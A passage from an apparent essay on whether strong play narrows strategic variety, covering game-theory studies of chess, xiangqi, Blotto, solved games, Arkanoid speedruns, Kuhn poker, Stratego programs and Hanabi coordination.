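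Czarnecki and colleagues also used their tables of results to find out how many past opponents a learner needs to keep to avoid going round in cycles. They started with a collection of the weakest agents in the table. At each step, they replaced the oldest agent in the collection with one that beat the current members on average. If several qualified, they chose the weakest, to avoid making progress artificially easy.

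Small collections of agents went round in cycles in all the real games. Larger ones climbed further before getting stuck, and above a critical size they reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. The collection has to be large enough to cover the styles at its current level, so that a new agent cannot join by countering only a few of them. One agent was enough in an artificial game that consists only of a ladder, while no collection was large enough in another that consists only of cycles.

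If the widest part of the spinning top lies in the middle, a learner that starts above it needs less variety. This may be why programs that begin by imitating human experts, or that search ahead, can manage with simpler training. In these experiments, variety helps the learner reach the highest level of skill, and the learner can then do without it. The evidence is also limited, since the "learner" picked ready-made agents from a table and never invented a strategy.

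### Blotto, where the clusters keep growing

In the game of Blotto, two players secretly divide their units among several fields. Each player scores the number of fields where they have more units than the opponent, minus the number where they have fewer. Czarnecki and colleagues used 10 units and 5 fields, which allows 1,001 divisions. The clusters of strategies kept growing as skill increased, so the strongest players had to mix more strategies than mid-level players.

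Three simple divisions form a cycle. The division (3, 3, 3, 1, 0) beats (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) by three fields to two, but loses to (4, 4, 1, 1, 0) by two fields to one, with two ties. And (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) beats (4, 4, 1, 1, 0) by three fields to two. The fields are also interchangeable. A player who always left the fifth field empty would be easy to exploit, so players must shuffle the fields, and (4, 4, 1, 1, 0) alone has 30 arrangements.

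Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with a three-card deck, showed a shape like Blotto's. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that the real games differ because players move in sequence. Blotto and Kuhn poker also differ in hiding some information from each player. In games like chess and Go, where both sides see everything, there is always a perfect strategy that involves no randomising. When information is hidden, even the best players may have to randomise, as good poker players do.

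Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that games devised for theoretical study may pose problems that do not matter for AI in real-world games. The referee concluded almost the opposite, that board games are the toy problems, which researchers use as stand-ins for real strategic interaction, and that findings about them may not transfer. Blotto is evidence for the referee's view, because dividing limited forces between several places without knowing what a rival will do is a common problem outside games. Whichever view is right, Blotto is a counterexample to any general law that skill narrows the range of good strategies.

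### Human games of chess and xiangqi

Those experiments used only programs, and a weakened program does not play like a weak human. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), Sanjaya, Wang and Yang therefore collected over a billion records of human games from two online servers, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They sampled 120,000 games a month from Lichess.

A person's complete strategy is impossible to observe, so Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players by Elo rating and treated each band of ratings as one strategy. Elo predicts the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings. They filled the payoff table with the average results between bands. Nash clusters were largest and cycles of three were most common between 1300 and 1700 points. Both measures were lower above and below that range in every year from 2013 to 2020. Most players are also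 rated in that range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that people get stuck there because they meet so many counter-strategies.

But grouping players by rating hides differences in style, because an attacking player and a defensive player with the same rating fall into the same band, where their differences average out. Ratings also rank players, so a higher band should nearly always beat a much lower one, and cycles can arise only between bands that are close together. A lead of 10 rating points gives an expected score of 51.4%. An average over 1,000 games can easily be off by 1.6 percentage points, so chance alone could reverse the result and create a cycle.

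Sanjaya and colleagues used the score predicted by the ratings when two bands had no games against each other. These predictions can never form a cycle. Such gaps are presumably most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. The method could produce at least part of the bulge even if human chess had no real cycles, because the table contains noisy real results in the middle and smooth predictions at the ends.

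*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found the widest clusters in the middle of the ratings. It used far less data, a little over 10,000 games. If it used 50 rating bands, for example, there would be about four games for each pair of bands and each choice of colours.

They also reported a cycle among three versions of a xiangqi program, taken from different stages of self-play. The first version beat the second with probability 0.62, the second beat the third with probability 0.54, and the third beat the first with probability 0.63. (The paper names the wrong winner for the last pair, apparently by mistake.) Each pair played at least 100 games. If two equally strong players played 100 games, a given one of them would win by 54 to 46 or more about a quarter of the time. The cycle may be real, but this is weak evidence for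 it.

### What happens with more games per pair

Records of human play rarely contain enough games between the same two opponents. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) uses results for 1,958 professional StarCraft II players, and only 1.9% of the possible pairs ever played each other.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) looks at what happens when the records are better. Two of the three researchers had worked on the spinning-top paper. They point out that Elo ratings assume more than a clear order of players. If Ann is a 2-to-1 favourite over Ben, and Ben is a 2-to-1 favourite over Carl, the formula makes Ann a 4-to-1 favourite over Carl. A game can have a clear order without obeying this rule.

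When the rule fails, Elo can rank players in the wrong order. Suppose Ann beats both Ben and Carl 55% of the time, while Ben beats Carl 90% of the time. If each pair plays one game, Ann can expect 1.10 wins and Ben 1.35. Elo therefore ranks Ben first, although Ann is the favourite against both of them.

Bertrand and colleagues instead give each player two numbers, *u* and *v*, and set the logarithm of the odds that player *i* beats player *j* to

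*u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ*u*ⱼ.

If every *v* is positive, this equals *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ(*u*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ/*v*ⱼ), so the player with the higher ratio *u*/*v* is always the favourite and the players form a ladder. The ratio measures a player's strength, and *v* measures how consistently the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. When the points (*u*, *v*) surround the origin, the players form a cycle instead. Any table of results is a sum of such patterns, and at most one of them can be a ladder. Fitting the largest pattern to the data therefore indicates whether a game is mainly a ladder or mainly a cycle.

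The chess data consisted of 4.7 million Lichess games between a player rated at least 2400 and one rated at least 2200. Once the data were limited to pairs with more than 80 games against each other, the results gave a complete ranking of the players, with no cycles. StarCraft II results fit such a ranking less well, even among pairs with more than 200 games. Apparent cycles in elite chess records with fewer games per pair may therefore be mostly noise, which is another reason to be careful with the rating-band studies.

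The chess result is consistent with the idea that style matters little among strong players. But it can't show whether style matters more among average players, because they seldom face one opponent 80 times and the data contain no comparable group of them. The elite results would look the same if players at every level could be ranked in a single order of strength. The largest pattern in the data may also hide smaller cycles.

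### Similar players and imperfect champions

If cycles do become rarer among strong players, the reason may be that the players have become alike rather than that the game has few strong strategies. In the simulations in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024), populations usually became more ladder-like as competitors' traits grew more similar. When small changes in traits have small effects on results, the result between two nearly identical competitors depends almost entirely on whose traits are further in the direction that currently improves results. Positions along a single direction always form a ladder. Strong human players study the same openings and learn from the same programs, so cycles among them could become rarer for this reason even while good and very different strategies remain untried.

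The strongest players in a sample also fall short of perfect play, even when they are better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and beat it in more than 97% of games when it ran at superhuman settings. These opponents do not play Go well, but they trick KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts can learn to do the same without a computer. Versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack still had the weakness. If ordinary strong players can beat these opponents, as seems likely, then the players, the opponents and KataGo form a cycle that extends above the best human play. In xiangqi, Li and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a standard self-play program, and it won about a quarter of the games. A similar opponent won only 8% of games against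 their own program, which had trained against a mixture of opponents.

In games like chess and Go, no cycle can include a perfect strategy. By definition, a perfect strategy never loses a two-game match with colours swapped, so two perfect strategies always draw the match. This doesn't limit how many perfect strategies there are or how differently they play. Two perfect players could choose different openings and attack on different sides of the board, and the number of cycles would still be zero.

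## What perfect play looks like in solved games and speedruns

Researchers know how perfect players would play some games smaller than chess and Go, and how they would finish a game of chess, but not how they would open a game of chess or Go. Where perfect play is known, we can count the perfect moves instead of inferring them from the habits of strong players, and check whether people can make sense of them.

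### Solving a game from the end

The usual method, retrograde analysis, starts from finished games and works backwards. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing an empty pile has already lost. A player facing one, two or three counters can take them all and win. With four counters, every move leaves the opponent one, two or three, so the player to move loses. With five, six or seven, the player to move can leave four and win, but with eight the player to move loses again.

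In every winning position of this game, the only move that wins is the one that leaves a multiple of four. A perfect player therefore has a choice only in losing positions, where all three moves are equally good because none of them helps.

A chess tablebase records the result, under perfect play, of every position with a given set of pieces. To build one, a program lists the positions and marks each checkmate as a loss for the mated player. It then marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move gives the opponent a win. It repeats this step until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, which the program has already solved.

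*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know who wins but not how, as with Hex on large boards. It is weakly solved if we also know a strategy that achieves this result from the start of the game. It is strongly solved if we know the result of every position that can arise, which also gives us every perfect move. A weak solution needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so it may not show how many other replies are equally good.

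### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards through all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer and compressed the results into a 237-gigabyte database. They also searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached positions in the database. The project began in 1989 and ended in 2007 with a proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

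The forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, a tiny fraction of the total, partly because the proof could leave out so many alternatives. After one of Black's opening moves, for example, White has seven replies. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that one draws and that the other six are no better for White, but they didn't need to find out which of the six also draw. For the same reason, their proof doesn't always show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. They thought a strong solution was unlikely soon, because even a well-compressed table of every position would take about 10^18 bytes.

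Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs, has about 10^28 positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that it too is a draw. The proof required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. This is again a weak solution, so Takizawa's program never loses but may fail to exploit an opponent's blunder. He suggests the term "semi-strong" for a solution that always makes the best move, even after mistakes, and leaves finding one to future work.

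Takizawa's program follows the same game until its opponent deviates, so two copies of it would play that game every time. It could have been a different game, because Takizawa had to break ties between positions with equal estimated values when choosing which to prove. He preferred positions that appear often in a collection of 61,549 human games, so the perfect game the program repeats partly reflects which openings people like.

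Games between human checkers players became repetitive long before anyone solved checkers. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that tournament players consider the standard starting position "boring", so organisers choose the first three moves at random. The extra variety comes from this random selection, not from players trying to win.

### Chess endgames

Chess remains unsolved, but tablebases strongly solve every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* announces a free set that covers about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes. With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10^16 positions. According to Lichess' *Op1*, a newer set covers 1.3% of these in 63 tebibytes. It contains positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote unless something is captured first. About half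 the eight-piece endings that people reach are of this kind. Lichess says a full eight-piece set is "not on the horizon".

A table that records only wins, draws and losses is not enough to play from. If several moves win, they all have the same result, and ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) observes that "better" and "worse" lose their meaning. A player who picks any winning move each time could move between winning positions for ever without giving checkmate. Tablebases therefore also record some measure of distance, and the winner chooses a move that reduces it.

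Lichess describes three such measures. The first counts the moves to checkmate. The second counts the moves to the next winning capture, winning promotion or checkmate, whichever comes first, which resembles how people think about simplifying a won game. The third counts the moves to the next capture or pawn move, because a player may claim a draw if each side makes fifty moves without one. A program using the third measure pushes its pawns as early as it can, which Lichess says doesn't always look natural to people. The three measures can recommend different winning moves in the same position, so at least some of the strangeness of tablebase play comes from the measure its makers chose rather than from the goal of winning.

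### How many moves are perfect

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check by hand. All nine opening moves lead to a draw under perfect play, but some leave the second player more safe replies than others.

| First move | Replies that keep the draw | Which replies |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 of 8 | Any corner |
| Corner | 1 of 8 | The centre |
| Middle of a side | 4 of 8 | The centre, the two nearest corners, the opposite side |

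Against a perfect opponent, the first player in tic-tac-toe has no reason to prefer any of the nine opening moves. But an opponent who replies at random makes a losing move seven times in eight after a corner opening and half the time after any other. An agent that cares about beating weak opponents should therefore open in a corner, though it still has four corners to choose from. A slight addition to the goal can break most ties between equally good moves.

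*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used tablebases to examine decisions in chess endings with six pieces or fewer. The data contained 24.6 million decisions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 from international tournaments. The study left out positions that were already lost, where no move can make the result worse. For each remaining position, it counted the legal moves and the blunders, meaning moves that turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

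Positions where every move but one keeps the result were common in both sets of games, as were positions where only one move does. Perfect play in these endings therefore switches between wide choice and forced moves. Many of the forced moves are easy to find, such as the only way to recapture a piece.

The effect of the distance measure is clearest in very long wins. The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. On 13.2% of White's turns in the published line, only one move wins at all. On another 72.9%, several moves win but only one wins as quickly as possible. White could have played a different winning move on about 87% of turns, but on only about 14% if it had to mate in the fewest moves.

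Counting winning moves somewhat exaggerates the variety, though. A player who moves the queen aside and then back on the next turn can still win, but this detour isn't a different plan. Haworth (2014), in *Chess Endgame News*, uses an endgame notation that distinguishes the only move that keeps the result, the fastest move, and moves tied for fastest. The notation also marks moves that are unique if we ignore alternatives that merely undo what has just happened.

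### Whether perfect endgames look arbitrary

The 549-move win is understandable at first. On move 6 White promotes a pawn to a knight instead of a queen, because the knight gives check, which prevents Black from capturing White's queen. After that, neither side captures anything for about 500 moves. Under tournament rules, Black could have claimed a draw after the first fifty of those moves.

A chess writer who played through a shorter example, a 262-move win with rook and knight against two knights, found it eerie. He thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. Ken Thompson, who built early five-piece tablebases, compared facing one to playing chess against God. *Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (2010) recounts that his tables found wins requiring more than 100 perfect moves in endings previously believed to be drawn. The sceptic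 in the 2022 discussion was right about wins like these.

But they are extreme cases, and people know about them because they are extreme. King and rook against king, which beginners learn to win, is at the other end of the scale. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) gives a strategy for it that covers all 175,168 positions with White to move. The strategy is built from a few ideas, such as the "room" left to the black king, and takes about a page to describe, whereas a tablebase would store each position separately.

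An ending can still be interesting when only one move is correct. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish that a single bishop move into the corner would have saved Black in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Lichess's tablebase confirms it, and annotators give the move two exclamation marks. Composers even look for uniqueness. According to *Position criticality in chess endgames*, some 50,000 composed studies challenge White to find an effectively unique route to a win, and deciding whether the route is unique enough takes artistic as well as technical judgment. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) likewise accepts a computer-made position as a puzzle only if the solver has one clearly best move.

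Endgame studies, unlike the longest tablebase wins, have an explanation short enough for a person to follow. Composers select for this, so we can't infer from their studies how often it is true of perfect play in general. But the studies do show that play can be meaningful even when the player has no alternatives.

Perfect play can also be dull because it is too easy to understand. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play. If they are right, any game in which neither side spoils the draw is perfect. The same chess writer pointed out that this includes quiet games like those of weak club players, who exchange a few pieces and develop the rest. There must be an enormous number of such games, and hardly anyone would want to watch them.

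### Speedruns

A speedrunner has no opponent, and in many older games even the random events depend on the player's inputs. The whole run can then be planned in advance as a list of button presses, with no need to include replies to other moves. Players who make tool-assisted runs write this list in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. They work one frame at a time, usually a sixtieth of a second, and go back to change any input they can improve.

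The fastest route through a game often skips most of what the designers made. *Elden Ring* (2022) is a fantasy game meant to occupy even skilled players for many hours. By May 2022, players could finish it in under seven minutes by running through a few doors and twitching on the spot to trigger a glitch that threw the character across the world at enormous speed. The sceptic argued that developers keep patching their games because play otherwise collapses into whatever trick works best. No developer could patch the universe to stop a paperclip maximiser from using a similar trick, although the universe would also have to contain one.

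Speedrunners preserve variety by changing the goal. In *Submission #10180*, HappyLee (2026) and a partner published a run that completes *Super Mario Bros.* without pressing the run button, a category HappyLee had worked on since 2008. Players also keep separate records for runs that allow glitches and runs that don't. But an agent that wanted only the fastest finish would have no use for a slower category.

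Within one category, gains can shrink to almost nothing because the records have reached the limit. This happened in *Dragster*, an Atari racing game that lasts less than six seconds. The blog post *What happens if a modern constraint satisfaction and optimization program decides to...* gives the best human time as 5.61 seconds and the best tool-assisted time as 5.57. One player claimed 5.51 in 1982, but nobody matched it in 35 years, and a speedrunner who analysed the game's code concluded that it was impossible in normal play.

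### The Arkanoid "solution"

The sceptic's best example was *Arkanoid*, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into blocks. A programmer called Chef_Stef tackled it with a brute-force search, and Boing Boing (2019) reported the result. The sceptic compared the approach to a chess endgame database because it searches through the game's possibilities without using glitches.

Chef_Stef explains the method on TASVideos, a site that publishes tool-assisted runs. He rewrote the game's rules as a much faster program and checked the copy by replaying an older run on it. The player can press any combination of eight buttons on each frame, so a ten-second level has 256^600, or about 10^1445, possible sequences of inputs. Nearly all of them differ only in ways that don't matter, because the ball is usually nowhere near the paddle. His program therefore branched only where an input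 could change what happened next, such as the angle of a bounce, which left about 10^15 possibilities. It dropped any branch that lost a ball or took longer than the best time so far. The search ran for about a year on six processor cores.

The result was more than a minute faster than the previous record, but it was not the end.

| Year | Time | Seconds gained | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 12:26.80 | | Inputs chosen by a human player |
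| 2019 | 11:11.18 | 75.6 | Brute-force search |
| 2023 | 10:56.12 | 15.1 | A different search with fewer restrictions |
| 2025 | 10:20.61 | 35.5 | Another controller and better searching |

Chef_Stef had never claimed to have solved the whole game. The program searched only six of the 36 levels exhaustively. For eleven others he made assumptions that were very unlikely to be wrong, and for the remaining nineteen he took bigger shortcuts. *Submission #8315* (eien86, 2023) beat his run using a search with different restrictions. In the TASVideos discussion, a reader noticed that the new run deliberately loses a ball on level 32, which the 2019 search had ruled out from the start.

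Most of the 2025 improvement came from actions the old search didn't include. *Arkanoid* originally had its own controller with a dial, and eien86 discovered by experimenting that an emulator would accept any dial position on any frame, which let the paddle jump across the screen instantly. No search over the ordinary controller's buttons could have found this. A record that has stopped improving is good evidence of a limit when someone has inspected the rules, as in *Dragster*, but much weaker evidence when nobody is sure what actions are possible. This supports the case for variety, since an AI in the physical world would have no source code to inspect, though it might eventually learn physics well enough for this not to matter.

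More control also made the problem simpler. The game's random events depend partly on the score, so the fastest way to play one level could leave a score that slowed down later levels. For this reason, the 2019 run played levels 16 and 29 slightly slower than it could have. But eien86 found that the dial's 160 positions were enough to produce the desired random events whatever the score, so each level could be optimised separately.

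Even the 2025 run is imperfect, since it is 26 frames slower on level 23 than the 2019 run. eien86 put this down to limited memory and a poorly tuned scoring rule in the search. Such programs don't always beat people, either. eien86 (2026) describes a *Pac-Man* competition in which a run made with the same kind of search lost to every other entry.

### Watching the same run again

In the 2022 discussion, the defender of variety said he enjoyed watching tool-assisted runs and expected a paperclip maximiser to resemble one. The sceptic thought a speedrun was interesting only while someone was working it out, and found the play in the *Arkanoid* run meaningless.

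Viewers' reactions give the defender some support. In the forum thread *Watch a year of brute force beat Arkanoid in 11 minutes*, one person was amazed that the program never lost a ball, while another said that following the three balls made them twitchy. The 2025 run delighted commenters on TASVideos, but they are enthusiasts reacting to a new record, and their delight doesn't show how they would feel on the thousandth viewing.

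One exchange there resembles the problem with chess endings. A viewer thought some levels could be faster, because the balls seemed slow to hit the last block. Eien86 replied that a level ends only when the game has finished adding up the points, so the program breaks most of the blocks early and can leave one or two standing while the game finishes counting. The play looked clumsy but had a simple reason, which the viewer could appreciate once Eien86 had explained it.

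The 2025 run also contains movements that serve no purpose in the game. The search had found a solution in which the paddle stood still until it was needed, but eien86 felt that it lacked "spice". Because people would be watching, eien86 wrote another program to make the paddle dance about whenever its position didn't affect the result. The dancing doesn't make the run any slower.

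## Games whose best play is random or has several solutions

A perfect chess player could publish a complete strategy in advance without being at a disadvantage, because knowing the replies wouldn't help an opponent win. A poker player can do this only by randomising. If she bets only with good cards, opponents will fold whenever she bets, and she'll win very little with those cards. If she also bets with some bad cards, chosen at random, opponents can't tell which kind she has. Simultaneous moves create the same need to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

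In chess, the value of a move depends on the position it leads to. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that when players hide information, the value of a decision also depends on what they would have done in other circumstances. A player's bet with a king earns more if her opponents know that she would sometimes bet with a jack.

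### Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) solves a version of poker small enough to work out by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot and draw a card, and the third card stays face down. Ann can check (pass without betting) or bet one chip. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose his first chip, or call by adding another. If she checks, Ben can check or bet, and after a bet Ann can fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains two chips after a call and one chip otherwise.

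Several decisions are easy. A player facing a bet should call with the king and fold with the jack, and Ben should bet his king if Ann checks. Neither player should bet with the queen, because an opponent with the jack will fold and one with the king will call. Ann still has to decide how often to bet with the jack (probability *a*), how often to bet with the king (*k*), and how often to call with the queen after she has checked and Ben has bet (*c*). She wants to choose these probabilities so that Ben can't gain by guessing.

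Suppose Ann bets a jack with probability *a* and a king with probability *k*. When she bets and Ben has the queen, folding loses him one chip. Calling wins him two chips if she has the jack and loses him two if she has the king, so his average gain from calling is (2*a* − 2*k*)/(*a* + *k*). The two options are equally good when this equals −1, which gives *k* = 3*a*. If Ann bets her king more than three times as often as her jack, Ben should always fold the queen. If she bets it less than three times as often, he should always call.

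Now suppose Ann checks and Ben has the jack. He will lose one chip if he checks too. Compared with checking, a bluff gains him two chips if Ann folds a queen and costs him one more chip if she calls with a queen or a king. Ann always checks a queen, but checks a king only with probability 1 − 3*a*. Bluffing and checking are therefore equally good when

2(1 − *c*) − *c* − (1 − 3*a*) = 0,

which gives *c* = *a* + 1/3.

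Under these two conditions, Ann can choose any value of *a* from 0 to 1/3, since a larger value would make 3*a* more than 1. The table shows three of her infinitely many perfect strategies.

| | *a* = 0 | *a* = 1/6 | *a* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets with the jack | never | 1/6 of the time | 1/3 of the time |
| Bets with the king | never | 1/2 of the time | always |
| Calls with the queen after checking | 1/3 of the time | 1/2 of the time | 2/3 of the time |
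| Hands she opens with a bet | none | 2 in 9 | 4 in 9 |
| Average result per hand | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |

Ben has only one perfect strategy, which is to bluff with the jack a third of the time after a check and call with the queen a third of the time after a bet. Whichever of her perfect strategies Ann uses against it, she averages −1 chip with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and +7/6 with the king. Overall, she loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because she has to act first.

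A spectator could easily tell some of these perfect players apart, since one never opens with a bet and another does so in almost half of all hands. But Ann can't combine their habits freely. If she always bets the king and never the jack, Ben can fold his queen whenever she bets. If Ben knows her strategy, she then loses on average at least 1/9 of a chip per hand, twice as much as necessary, however well she plays her queen.

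Kuhn found that Ann has a family of solutions to choose from only when the bet is exactly as large as the ante, the chip each player puts in at the start. If the bet is slightly smaller, her only perfect strategy is close to the right-hand column of the table. If it is slightly larger, she should never open with a bet, as in the left-hand column. When the bet is twice the ante, neither player needs to randomise. Kuhn adds that games with unique optimal strategies are "dense in the space of all games", so an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs can remove the choice.

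But such changes still leave near-ties. If the bet were 1% larger than the ante, each of Ann's old strategies would earn her at most a fiftieth of a chip less per hand than the new best one. A perfect maximiser would still drop them, but a learner would need very many hands to notice the difference.

### Poker and Stratego programs

Researchers measure how close a strategy is to equilibrium by its exploitability, the average amount it loses to an opponent who knows it and plays the best response. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a program for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Cepheus learned by playing against itself. At each decision, its training method kept a running total of how much better each action would have done than the program's actual play, and favoured actions with high totals.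 The best possible opponent would win about one big blind (a standard forced bet) per thousand hands from Cepheus. *Heads Up Limit Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of the original announcement, calls the game "essentially weakly solved". Cepheus still randomises, as any near-perfect player of this game must.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) introduced Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit hold'em. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against professionals, five at a time from a group of fifteen, and won money, though at a lower rate than the best two-player programs. Pluribus learned without human games, so comparing its play with that of professionals partly tests whether human habits are sound. Its play supported the professionals' view that merely matching the big blind before the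 first shared cards appear is usually a mistake. But it made far more "donk bets" than they do, calling at the end of one betting round and then opening the next with a bet. People usually consider this play dumb, like a donkey, according to *Let's Read*, a reader's notes on the paper.

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash, whose play converges to a Nash equilibrium, had reached the all-time top three on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota and colleagues question how much the ranking meant, because most players had already left the site and DeepNash's opponents were far from the top level. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players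 it faced.

Ataraxos, the program built by Sokota and colleagues, won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The researchers had told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos used the same policy throughout, but it picked a new random arrangement of pieces for each game and chose its moves partly at random. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

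While training Ataraxos, Sokota and colleagues rewarded it for playing randomly and gradually reduced this reward. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play became too predictable. It then struggled to learn more, and opponents could often exploit it easily. In the successful run, both its arrangements and its moves became steadily less random as it grew stronger, but they did not collapse to a single choice.

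Ataraxos also simulates possible continuations before each move, using its own network to play both sides. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for departing from its trained strategy, its rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 it achieved without simulation. Without the penalty, the program chose moves that exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

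Randomness also makes results less certain. Sokota and colleagues note that competent players beat top players more often in Stratego than in chess, because strong play in Stratego requires so much randomising. The pattern is similar in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players can't see the whole map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its agent beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, so the humans still won about a quarter and a third of their games respectively.

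### Games in which players have to match

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players don't have to agree on which equilibrium to use. Any of Ann's perfect strategies in Kuhn poker is in equilibrium with Ben's, so he doesn't need to know which one she has chosen. Agreement can matter when there are more players or when their interests overlap. Brown and Sandholm give the example of several lemonade sellers who each choose a place on a circular path and want to be as far from the others as possible. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to arrange it. If each seller independently works out a different arrangement and takes their own place in it, the spacing will probably be uneven.

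When players share a goal, their choice of equilibrium can matter more than anything else they do. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and both score a point if they choose the same one. An agent that trains with a copy of itself soon settles on a lever and always scores with that copy, but agents that trained separately usually settle on different levers and score nothing when paired. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, strangers should both choose it, because it is the only one they can identify without having met. Agents trained by ordinary self-play would never choose it, because partners who have practised together can score a full point with any of the other nine.

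Hu and colleagues tested the same idea in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players try to build five coloured stacks in the right order, for up to 25 points. A player can use a turn to give a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Partners can also agree that a hint means something else, such as "blue" for "play your leftmost card".

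For each of four training methods, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with different random seeds and neural network layouts. They then paired each agent with itself and with the other eleven.

| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
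| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents in the first row played very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with one another they scored little more than if they had barely played. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint to mean it should play the second card. The extra task in the third row was to predict whether each of the agent's own cards was ready to play, safe to discard or neither, which encouraged agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

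Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' own method, renames the colours at random, separately for each player, in every training game. Agents then can't agree on a private meaning for "blue", because one player's blue may be the other's red.

The method works because the rules of Hanabi treat all five colours alike. If two partners swap the colours' roles throughout a successful code, their average score stays exactly the same. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to rename the colours, so a code that gives each colour a different role has 119 equally good counterparts. More skill can't eliminate the choice among these codes, because even a perfect code would have equally perfect counterparts. Giving agents the additional goal of doing well with strangers can eliminate it, because they then have a reason to avoid arbitrary signals.

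But the difference between 23.97 and 2.52 is an extreme case. Hu and colleagues also tested a published self-play agent, which they selected for playing well with others. It averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds. The amount of variety therefore depends on the training method and network design as well as the game.

People had similar trouble with unfamiliar conventions. Hu and colleagues asked twenty members of a board game club to play one game with this self-play agent and one with their best Other-Play agent. The players averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the Other-Play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 85% of games with the first and 45% with the second.

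Later work has reduced the mismatch but not removed it. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 with other agents. The gap was much smaller for agents trained by a new method, which at its first level teaches them to take a partner's actions at face value and use no conventions.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether differences in program code produce further mismatches. The researchers trained 22 versions of Other-Play on another cooperative game, Yokai, and kept the 11 that learned to play well. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points with one another, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, so changing the code made no measurable difference beyond that of changing the random seed. The researchers also noticed that scores between agents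 tend to cluster around several values, as one would expect if each agent settles on one of a few conventions.

### Randomness and novelty

A sceptic could accept all these results and still say the variety is limited, because choosing at random among known options adds no new ideas. Kuhn poker has thirty possible hands, counting each combination of deal and betting as a different hand, and perfect players produce at most sixteen of them. Someone who has watched all sixteen still can't predict which will come next, but it will be one they have already seen.

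Conventions add little variety for another reason. Once an agent has learned to use "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", it does so in every game. A second agent that uses "red" instead behaves the same way except for the choice of colour.

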